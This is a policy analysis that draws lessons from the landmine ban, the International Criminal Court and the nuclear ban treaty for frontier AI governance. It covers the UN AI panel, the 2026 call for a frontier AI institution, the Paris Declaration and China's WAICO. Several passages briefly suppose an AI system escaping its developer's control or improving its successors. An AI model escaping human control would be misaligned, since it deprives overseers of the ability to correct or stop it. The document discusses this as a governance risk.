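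The United States has also funded mine clearance and aid for victims without joining the treaty. The three largest donors in 2024 were the United States, Germany and the European Union, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). The work therefore depended on a government that had no obligation to keep funding it. UN News (2025) reported that programmes in Afghanistan, Iraq, Yemen, Colombia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe shut down when the United States froze the money in 2025.

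### The members that left

For 25 years no state left the mine treaty. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal, saying that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland followed in April. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February.

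All five had regularly voted for the UN resolution and had condemned Russia's mines in Ukraine. Their generals had not asked for the weapon either. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces opposed withdrawal, saying that other weapons were far more efficient and that mines did little against armoured troops. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could meet its military aims without leaving the treaty. Three months later the ministers overruled that advice. The military case for mines is unlikely to have changed so quickly, so the decision probably had more to do with showing resolve and keeping every option open.

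Ukraine, also a member, told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty until the end of its war with Russia. The treaty doesn't allow suspension, and a withdrawal cannot take effect while the state is fighting a war. ICBL-CMC argues that Ukraine knew this when it joined, and that a ban on a weapon of war matters most in wartime. This is convincing as a reading of the law, but it also shows why a state that expects to be invaded might refuse to join. The United States had asked for a wartime exit for much the same reason.

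The landmine treaty still has 162 members, because Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined as five others left. Those five were only 3 per cent of the membership, but they were among the members most likely to need landmines. Most members have no powerful enemy across the border and gave up little by joining. Of NATO's 32 members, 31 belonged to the treaty in 2025 and 26 do now.

Hermon and Siekierski (2026), in *Executive Summary*, a note for Canada's Library of Parliament, describe the withdrawals from the landmine treaty as part of wider pressure on arms control agreements. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated that they will start making mines again.

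### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and, in narrower circumstances, aggression, when national courts are unable or unwilling to do so. Trinidad and Tobago revived the idea of such a court at the United Nations in 1989. By 1998 about 60 "like-minded" states, including Canada and Germany, were pushing for a strong court with the help of hundreds of campaign groups. That July, a conference in Rome adopted the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The United States and China voted against. Russia voted in favour and signed in 2000 but never ratified the treaty. It withdrew its signature in 2016, shortly after the court's prosecutor described Russia's presence in Crimea as an occupation.

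The dispute was over whom the court could try. The court has power over crimes committed on a member's territory, whatever the nationality of the accused. An American soldier could therefore face trial for acts in Afghanistan, which is a member, even though the United States is not. The United States wanted the Security Council, where it has a veto, to decide which cases went ahead. China also objected to a court that could try citizens of non-members, and to a prosecutor who could open cases independently.

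About 125 states have joined the International Criminal Court, and it has influenced what some of them do at home. Its prosecutor began a preliminary examination of Colombia's civil war in 2004 and warned the government against amnesties for the worst crimes. The 2016 peace agreement set up a special tribunal instead, and the prosecutor closed the examination in 2021. But by the end of 2025 the court had convicted fewer than a dozen people of the crimes it was founded to punish, all in African cases.

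The court has had much less effect on powerful outsiders. In March 2023 its judges issued a warrant for President Putin over the removal of children from Ukraine. He stayed away from a summit in South Africa that August, because South Africa is a member and would have had a duty to arrest him. A year later he visited Mongolia, another member, which did not arrest him. The warrant has made travel harder for him, but the war has continued.

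American policy toward the International Criminal Court has depended on whom the court was investigating. A 2002 law lets the President use all necessary means to free Americans the court detains, and the United States persuaded about a hundred countries to promise not to hand Americans over. But it allowed the Security Council to refer Darfur, in Sudan, to the court in 2005, voted to refer Libya in 2011, and later shared evidence on Russian crimes in Ukraine.

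In 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, who was investigating American forces in Afghanistan. President Biden lifted them in 2021. Later that year a new prosecutor set aside the American part of the inquiry, citing limited resources. President Trump imposed new sanctions in 2025, largely because the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, and by the end of the year they covered eleven judges and prosecutors.

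These sanctions work because so many services are American. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge on the list, has described losing his accounts with companies such as Amazon and PayPal, and European banks have been wary of him too. In 2025 the court decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German product. The court is one of the most neutral institutions when judged by its seat, votes and staff, but this gave its judges little protection. An AI institution that investigated an American company would be vulnerable in the same way.

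### The nuclear ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons grew out of frustration with the disarmament promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the effort, together with the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. They followed the mine ban's model, stressing what the weapons do to people and negotiating under rules that gave no state a veto. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the text. The nuclear-armed states and almost all their allies stayed away. The Netherlands attended and cast the only vote against. The treaty took effect in January 2021, and 74 states had joined by late 2025.

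No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined the nuclear ban treaty. The United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that they did not intend ever to join, because the ban was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that they credit with keeping the peace in Europe and north Asia. They also objected that the treaty did nothing about the security fears that make states want nuclear weapons. The treaty leaves an authority that its members have yet to choose to do much of the checking that states have disarmed.

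Joining changed little in the members' conduct, since they had no nuclear weapons and nearly all had already promised never to acquire any. They have done more for people harmed by nuclear tests. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration that all members supported. They agreed on an international mechanism to help victims, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. The states that carried out the tests are outside the treaty and have no obligations under it. At the opening of the conference, the UN Secretary-General urged the remaining states to ratify, according to allAfrica (2026).

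There is some evidence that the ban has affected investors. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons, although the Dutch government had opposed the treaty. But these companies depend much more on government contracts than on any one shareholder. The campaign estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent about $73 billion on their arsenals in 2019 and $100 billion in 2024. The number of warheads worldwide fell over those years because the United States and Russia were dismantling old ones, but China's arsenal roughly doubled between 2017 and 2025, to about 600.

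The pressure on allies has also weakened. Germany, Norway and Belgium sent observers to the members' meetings in 2022 and 2023, but not in 2025. Supporters of the treaty point out that in 2020 the United States wrote to states that had ratified it, urging them to withdraw. This suggests American officials found the treaty at least a nuisance, though it did not change their plans for nuclear weapons.

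### What carries over to AI

These treaties achieved most where the danger was inside the member states. A government that clears its minefields makes its own farmers safer, whatever Russia does. Members of the mine treaty have destroyed 55 million mines, and states outside it hold somewhat under 50 million, so members held roughly half the stock. By contrast, no member of the nuclear ban has any warheads.

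Frontier AI is much closer to the nuclear case. States other than the United States and China have less than a fifth of the world's AI compute, and little of it trains leading models. Even if all of them agreed to stop training dangerous systems and kept their word, the riskiest work would continue in California and Beijing. If a system built there escaped its developer's control, or an attacker used it to hack into hospitals, the treaty's members would suffer like everyone else. A treaty without the great powers can change what its members do and may change what other states consider respectable, but it cannot stop a danger that arises in the states that stayed out.

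Members of an AI treaty would have commercial leverage that members of the nuclear ban lack, because AI companies want to sell everywhere, while companies that make warheads have no customers in Austria or Mexico. States that together make up a large market could require safety tests before a model goes on sale, and some developers would find it simplest to run those tests for all their customers. The requirement would not cover models that a company uses only for its own research or that an army keeps secret, and these may be the most dangerous.

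Stigma would also be harder to create for frontier AI than it was for landmines. Landmines had visible victims, a simple definition and a modest military value, so many armies could give them up. Frontier AI has great commercial and military value, and the same model can help a doctor or a hacker. A campaign would have a better chance against a particular use, such as weapons that choose human targets without a person's approval. Even then, the Baltic withdrawals from the landmine ban suggest that a frightened government may leave a treaty, and fear of falling behind drives an AI race.

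The best argument for going ahead without the great powers is that they may want the rules later. The United States opposed the criminal court and then found it useful against Sudan, Libya and Russia. If a serious accident changed opinion in Washington or Beijing, a treaty with trained staff and tested methods could save years of negotiation. Middle powers that support the 2026 call for an institution on frontier AI could make this argument. But the argument conflicts with the strategy of the mine and nuclear bans, which was to condemn a practice without exception. A treaty that condemns American and Chinese AI development as illegitimate may put more pressure on both governments but would be harder for them to join.

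## The United Nations panel and dialogue, and the 2026 call for a frontier AI institution

The mine ban, the criminal court and the nuclear ban imposed heavy obligations on their members, and the great powers stayed out. In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly took a less demanding first step on AI by creating a scientific panel and a meeting of governments, neither of which can oblige a state to do anything. In September 2026 leaders from 20 countries went further and signed a call for an institution that could set standards for frontier AI and help to check that developers follow them, but neither the United States nor China signed.

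### How the panel and the dialogue work

An advisory group to the UN Secretary-General proposed both bodies in September 2024. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus in August 2025, and no state, including the United States, asked for a vote.

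The panel's 40 members serve for three years. The Secretary-General invites applications and proposes a list of candidates for the General Assembly to appoint. About 2,600 people applied for the first panel. UN staff cannot serve, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The nationality rule stops the great powers from filling the panel with their own experts, so the United States and China, which have more than four fifths of the world's AI compute, have only a tenth of the seats.

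Each year the panel writes a report that should inform policy without prescribing it. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They chose to make no recommendations because, according to Tanner and colleagues, they thought advice would politicise the evidence. There is a good case for this. An American official can accept that developers lack reliable ways to control autonomous systems without accepting any particular law, and would be more likely to dispute the finding if it came with a demand for regulation. The drawback is that somebody else has to turn the findings into policy, and quickly. The panel warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

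The General Assembly also kept military uses of AI out of both bodies' work. That made agreement easier, but it excluded much of what drives the two great powers to race. The panel may study how AI finds flaws in software, but not how an army would use those flaws, so it can describe only part of the danger.

A week after the panel's first report appeared, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors argued in the online magazine Tech Policy Press that the report did not establish the panel's independence. Dignum had herself served on the advisory group that proposed the panel.

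Both governments and AI companies could influence the panel. CSIS found that many developing countries wanted states to shape it, while most Western ones wanted a merit-based process run by experts. The resolution compromised by letting the Secretary-General choose the members and states appoint them. Companies are probably the bigger problem, since the panel depends on what they choose to disclose. A company can withhold a test result at any time, and outsiders may not know it exists, while a government that dislikes a member's conclusions has to wait up to three years to oppose reappointment.

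### The first meeting in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. Companies, campaign groups and researchers attended the same sessions as governments.

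The organisers had spent six months collecting views and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups of contributors put safety first, but governments, alone among the groups, chose "capacity-building", meaning help for countries that lack computing power, data and trained people. Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate and worry more about going without the technology. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, reflected this priority in their summary, which CADE describes as calling for poorer countries to gain the capacity to develop and govern AI as well as access to it.

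This ranking matters for any institution that gives each state one vote. If states voted in line with their submissions, a body founded to make frontier AI safe could end up spending most of its money on data centres and training courses. The founders could avoid that by writing the safety tasks into the treaty, but they would still have to offer something to countries whose first concern is access.

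The co-chairs' summary records what participants said and does not bind anyone. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so the panel could continue after the meetings it writes reports for have ended. Tanner and colleagues summarised a discussion in which speakers were kept anonymous. Several participants still saw the Geneva session as a partial success, partly because it gave developing countries a real chance to influence the direction of AI governance. Others found it abstract. One thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing bodies instead of building new ones.

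### Washington objects, Beijing approves

The United States used to support international work on AI. In 2019 it endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and in 2024 it led a General Assembly resolution on AI. That changed in President Trump's second term. On 24 September 2025, the day before the UN launched the dialogue, his technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He also dismissed concern about existential risk as an "ideological fixation". The United States did not attend the launch, though Microsoft and Meta did.

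In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of panel members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Most American allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia. An American diplomat called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. The American vote had no practical effect, and two Americans took their seats on the panel.

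By July Washington had softened enough to send Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, to Geneva, where she spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. But on 1 September a White House official said that the United States would press the G20, a group of large economies that it chaired in 2026, not to create any new bodies for governing AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, points out that Washington was trying to stop others from setting up bodies that could write rules, while proposing none of its own. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. On 2 September Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, reported that the administration wanted the world to follow its lead on AI while its own officials disagreed about policy.

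American officials have a coherent case. They expect an international body to favour burdensome rules and to come under growing Chinese influence. They would prefer other countries to adopt American chips, models and standards, which would spread American rules without a treaty. They can also get safety information at home, so they may reasonably question what foreign inspectors would add. A June 2026 presidential order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release.

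They would add that the American scheme provides no information about Chinese models, whereas an international body that included China might. They would also say that the scheme gives other governments no assurance about American models except the word of the US government, which is trying to sell them.

China has taken nearly the opposite position. At the Security Council in September 2025, its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for rules based on international consensus and criticised "artificially imposed technological barriers", by which he meant American limits on chip exports. China wants every country to take part in governing AI and has warned against leaving it to a club of wealthy nations. It is also setting up its own organisation in Shanghai.

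CSIS interprets China's support as an attempt to reduce the American lead and gain influence while the United States withdraws. That is plausible, but the support could still be sincere, since a country in second place often benefits from common rules. China has given up very little so far by offering it. Neither UN body can inspect a data centre or delay a model, so it is still unknown whether Beijing would accept a body that could. At the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence.

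### A call from Helsinki and Oslo

The push for a stronger institution came from two small countries. In mid-September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly warned about the speed of AI development, and others in the industry voiced similar fears. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began calling his counterparts abroad. He told a Norwegian news agency that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)).

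On 21 September Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a one-page statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Twenty-two leaders signed it, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. (Finland's president and prime minister both signed.) The countries were:

- in Europe, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
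- elsewhere, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

A day later the Dutch government published the statement with 21 countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. South Korea was not on the original list either.

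China's absence is the more surprising of the two, because the leaders addressed their main request to the members of the United Nations, which China calls the proper place for AI governance, and several of them lead governments on good terms with Beijing. China may have seen the call as a Western initiative, preferred its own organisation, or disliked the part about verification, but it has given no public reason that would settle the matter.

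In President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Stubb explained the call by saying that countries could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that the right choice was to cooperate. The great powers face a similar choice. Støre added that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them, though the call itself contains no request for a slower pace.

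The leaders asked companies to introduce mandatory testing before release and to give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region can get expert help. They also asked UN members to build on existing bodies and to "explore creating an international institution" with three tasks.

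The wording is cautious, and the leaders did not promise to found anything. They did not specify where the institution would be based, how votes would be allocated, or what budget and staff it would have, so nobody can yet say whether it would be neutral. They wrote that it should "enable verification", which could mean sending inspectors or only developing methods that states then use on one another, although press reports described a body that would verify compliance itself.

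### What the three tasks would require

Setting standards is the easiest task to begin without the great powers. A group of states can agree on how to test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, and publish the method. Developers might use the method because customers or insurers ask for it. But the standard would bind a developer in California only when that developer sold to a member state.

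Verification needs access to the chips and the people who run them. The signatories could provide slightly more of this access than the size of their own AI industries suggests, because American companies operate large data centres in Ireland and the Netherlands and are building more in the United Arab Emirates. A new institution could test its inspection methods at these sites under the host country's law, on the same types of chip used in the United States. For instance, it could test whether inspectors can confirm that a cluster is serving customers and not training a new model, without seeing the model itself. The companies could respond by keeping their most sensitive training in the United States, where the inspectors would have no access.

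The call's most original proposal is to convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Earlier proposals, such as Belfield's, used compute thresholds. A capability threshold is based instead on what a model can do, so it stays meaningful however little compute a developer needs to reach it. Governments might agree to meet, for example, when a model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help, or when it can improve its own successors with little assistance.

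But somebody has to run the test and report the result. Suppose an American company finishes training a model in early March and finds two weeks later that it has passed the agreed hacking test. The company tells the US government, which examines the model for 30 days, and the model goes on sale in mid-April. Diplomats can meet within days, so a month is ample time for the institution to bring governments together. However, the institution learns about the result only if the company or the US government decides to tell it, and neither would have a duty to. If the company uses the model only for its own research, other governments may never hear of it.

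If crossing a threshold brings an international meeting and perhaps a delay, a company may also prefer to use a weaker test or run it later. The institution would need outside evaluators who choose the tests and have access to the model before it is released. The leaders asked for such evaluators, but in the part of the call addressed to companies, which the proposed institution has no stated power to enforce.

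### What followed by December

On 23 September, two days after the call appeared, the Security Council met to discuss AI and heard from heads of AI companies. The Council is the one UN body that can give binding orders to states, but none of its five members with a veto had signed the call. States could discuss the idea publicly there, but the Council was unlikely to carry it out.

The most substantial follow-up came in November, when the governments of nine countries and the heads of nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The declaration mentions the September call among the efforts it builds on. Five of the nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had already backed the call. The other four (Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone) had not signed it at its launch.

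The signatories agreed to work on a common way of evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promised to support tests by independent evaluators "where appropriate" and to maintain ways of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. This last promise covers models that rules on sales would not. On institutions, however, the declaration was weaker than the call, because the signatories agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for reporting incidents would help.

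Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed although the US government did not, so middle powers can get some commitments from American developers without going through Washington. But Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company. The developers that signed also promised to follow safety standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities". For American companies, the most powerful of these is the US government, and they would have to obey if it forbade them to show their models to foreign evaluators.

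Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). It also signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which the two governments plan to exchange knowledge about testing and advanced systems. The statement is not binding and does not mention a new institution. By early December, nobody had published a draft treaty for such an institution or offered it funding or premises.

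Britain chose a different route, through its G20 presidency. In the same week as the call, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the country as an honest broker for a global agreement (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he warned that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). He proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's year in the G20 chair, covering human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

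The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico article, reported on 4 December that Britain would first seek consensus on technical standards, based on four general principles. Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to tighten financial regulation after the crash of 2008. The obstacles include American reservations, Chinese ambitions, warnings from technology companies and disagreements within Burnham's government.

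### Found first and admit later, or wait for both

Supporters of the September call can argue that the willing countries should found the institution now and let the United States and China join later. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues instead that Britain can lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs both great powers on board. The London think tank also wants middle powers to organise, and in October its *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) had urged Britain to help them do so. The disagreement is about how much middle powers can achieve before the great powers agree.

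The best reason for going first is that international institutions take a long time to set up. Eisenhower's proposal for an atomic agency took three and a half years to become a working treaty, with both superpowers involved in the negotiations for most of that time. In a March report on how to break the deadlock in AI governance, Chatham House (2026) suggested that progress may be possible only when the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore. If that is right, it makes sense to prepare before a crisis what governments will want during one. The same report recommended back-channels between governments, like the Cold War telephone links, and better information sharing by AI companies, neither of which requires a treaty.

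Great powers have joined late before. The International Labour Organization began work in 1919 without the United States, which joined in 1934, after the Depression and a change of president had altered American politics. Membership imposed few obligations on the United States, because each ILO convention binds only the states that ratify it, and the United States has ratified very few. China also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty late, but it could keep its nuclear weapons, and the treaty already included the two states with the most. In neither case did a leading power accept limits on its most valuable technology because other countries had written them first.

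The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a closer comparison. It opened for signature in 1996 and cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Nine have not, including the United States and China, so it still binds nobody. Its founders nonetheless set up a preparatory commission in Vienna, which has built a worldwide network of monitoring stations that detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The United States and China signed the treaty and have helped pay for the commission, so each has backed verification without accepting a binding ban.

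An AI institution could copy that arrangement. The treaty's strict duties would wait for American and Chinese ratification, while a technical staff began developing tests and inspection methods at once. Neither great power could complain that outsiders had imposed rules on it, and either could send scientists. The weakness is that training runs are much harder to monitor from outside than nuclear explosions, which shake the ground thousands of kilometres away. Satellite images can show a data centre and help estimate its power use, but they cannot show what the chips are computing. The AI staff would therefore depend far more than the nuclear treaty's staff on cooperation from the two countries that had not ratified.

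Founding the institution first also carries a political risk. The US government has said it does not want new bodies, and it has ways to discourage them. Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and the European Union all joined the US-led Pax Silica in June, three months before their leaders signed the call. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica members want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models. A government that wants this reassurance may sign a one-page statement but hesitate to send inspectors into an American company's data centre.

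The order in which the great powers join could cause trouble too. China speaks well of UN institutions and might join early, particularly if the rules were light. American officials already suspect international bodies of serving Beijing, and a new one that included China but not the United States would seem to confirm that suspicion. The founders could reduce this risk by offering both countries the same terms on the same day and reserving a seat for each on the governing board, much as the atomic agency's board does for the most advanced nuclear states. Even then, one government could accept before the other.

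The G20 works by consensus, so if Britain treats American agreement as essential, it gives Washington a veto over the text. Stan notes that the G20 cannot create a regulator in any case, although governments often cite its language when they act at home. Brown's precedent is more encouraging than this suggests. The G20 summit he chaired in London in 2009 set up the Financial Stability Board, which has a small staff in Basel and includes both the United States and China. The board cannot compel its members, but it writes standards that many of them put into law. It came about because Brown had two advantages that Burnham does not yet have. A crash had just frightened every large government at once, and the American government of the day wanted stronger rules.

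Chatham House is right about the danger that most worries Støre and Stubb, because if a developer loses control of a system, it will most likely happen in the United States or China, neither of which has signed. That is a reason not to describe an early body as a safeguard against losing control, but not a reason to put off work that needs neither government's consent, such as writing tests, training inspectors and having them practise in the founders' own data centres. A founding group that did only this work would also leave the binding rules unwritten, so that American and Chinese officials could negotiate them before joining. The United States refused to join the International Criminal Court largely because other states had overridden its objections when they settled whom the court could try.

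## The World AI Cooperation Organization: an institution led by China

China had already spent a year founding its own AI institution when the leaders of 20 countries called for a frontier AI institution in September 2026. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is open to any state, and its main purpose is to help countries that have little AI of their own. It had 38 founding members by November, but the United States has not joined.

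### From a declaration to a treaty

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a declaration that President Xi Jinping issued in 2023. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for European standards bodies, two of the declaration's principles laid the groundwork for WAICO: respect for each country's sovereignty over AI, and the view that AI should be a public good that narrows the gap between rich and poor countries.

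Premier Li Qiang proposed a permanent organisation on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. The government published a thirteen-point action plan the same day. Li warned his audience, many of them from developing countries, of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. That November, Xi promoted the idea at a summit of Pacific Rim leaders and said the organisation could set governance rules, Armenpress reported. No country had formally announced that it would join until the treaty was signed, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

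The signing took place in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 29 signatories, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Many governments came to Shanghai that week for the World AI Conference but did not sign. The conference drew official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

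Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Of the 37 members at that point, SESEC counts 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. SESEC also cites a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half the world's territory and population. This overstates their share of the population, which is nearer two fifths. China alone accounts for more than two fifths of the members' combined population.

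China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the organisation had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). Xi had announced the organisation's creation in July, but the spokesman still described it as in preparation. The other members had signed the agreement but not yet ratified it.

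### What the agreement settles and what it leaves open

The agreement makes WAICO an independent organisation of governments, outside the UN system, with its headquarters in Shanghai. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation.

SESEC describes three priorities for WAICO. The first is to train people, share technology and support joint research, so that developing countries benefit from AI. The second is to match countries that need AI systems with suppliers, and to encourage members to build open-source software together. The third is to help the UN carry out its goals on development and digital cooperation. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a group of post-Soviet communications authorities,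 adds harmonising technical standards.

SESEC reported after the July signings that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. Neither SESEC's account nor the foreign ministry's gives a voting rule for the Council, a formula for sharing the costs, or the number of ratifications needed to bring the agreement into force. How far China controls the organisation will depend on these provisions, so any judgement of it now is provisional.

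WAICO clearly fails one of the usual tests of neutrality, the location of its headquarters. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, has offered to host a regional office, which would spread the organisation out a little.

The result of the test of votes depends on WAICO's voting rules. If each member has one vote and a majority decides, the other members could outvote China. If votes are weighted by contributions, China would probably have the most, and if the Council needs consensus, China can block any decision. Even with equal votes, the other members might not have much more control than the Soviet Union's partners had in Intersputnik, because China is the only WAICO member with a large frontier AI industry.

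Funding raises a similar problem. The Chinese government made the main promises at the launch, and if it also pays most of the running costs, the Secretariat will find it hard to refuse its requests. The nationality of the Secretariat's first head will be an early sign of how independent the staff are meant to be. Protecting secrets is less of a concern than in a body with inspectors, because none of WAICO's known tasks would take its staff into a company's data centre. But staff who match buyers with suppliers would learn what governments want to buy, and Chinese companies would value that information.

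### Fifteen bodies on one scale

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan with 14 other international bodies and documents on AI. They finished their draft in June, a month before the signing. For each case they recorded who may join, how much of the machinery of an organisation exists, and which principles its founding text emphasises. They summarised the principles in an index:

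orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

The index adds the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracts those for rights and safety. Each theme gets 0, 0.5 or 1, so the index can run from −2 to +3. The European Union's AI Act scores −2.0, which is possible only with full marks for rights and safety and zero for the other three themes. WAICO scores +2.0, which could come about in several ways. For example, it could have full marks for sovereignty, development and openness and one point in total for rights and safety (3 − 1), or full marks for two of the first three themes and zero for everything else (2 − 0). The paper gives only the totals, so a reader cannot tell from the score whether the plan for WAICO gave safety real weight or ignored it.

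The table shows seven of the fifteen cases. Breadth is scored from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for universal membership, and development from 0 to 2. Machinery is scored from 0 to 5, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

| Body or document | Who may join | Orientation | Breadth | Development | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
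| China's 2023 initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club of emerging economies | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| UN panel and dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States that share certain values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | States of one region | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

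Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing multilateral body is open to every state, sets no values test for membership, and focuses on development. Western-led groupings such as the Global Partnership on AI, which rich democracies launched in 2020, ask members to share democratic values. African and BRICS documents emphasize development but come from groups whose membership is regional or otherwise limited. On their chart, only WAICO and the 2023 declaration it grew out of combine universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development.

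The gap is narrower than it looks on the chart. UNESCO is open to every state, and its recommendation has the top mark for development and a positive orientation. It falls outside the corner that Guey and colleagues reserve for China's two entries only because they draw the line somewhere between +1.0 and +1.5, and half a point is the smallest difference the scoring allows. The scale is also lopsided, with three themes on one side and two on the other, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1. On these numbers, WAICO differs from UNESCO mainly in giving less weight to human rights.

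The study has other weaknesses, several of which its authors acknowledge. They scored WAICO from a founding statement, a kind of document that tends to contain broad promises, but scored many of its rivals from negotiated texts. They did not check whether other people would assign the same marks. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The scores may still be right, but they would be easier to trust if coders from elsewhere had also assigned marks. WAICO's mark of 1 for machinery is already out of date, since the organization now has a charter, a member list and, at least on paper, a secretariat.

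Guey and colleagues made three predictions that can now be checked. One was that members would mostly be developing countries absent from the Western-led bodies. This was correct, and none of the 37 states on SESEC's list belongs to the G7. But the prediction was a safe one, because it would also have come true if WAICO were simply a circle of China's diplomatic partners. It is more informative that India, Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico are not on the list, and neither is Thailand, whose prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference. About a fifth of the world's states have so far accepted an invitation that was open to all of them. The African Union has more members, 55, yet the study gives it a breadth of only 0.33.

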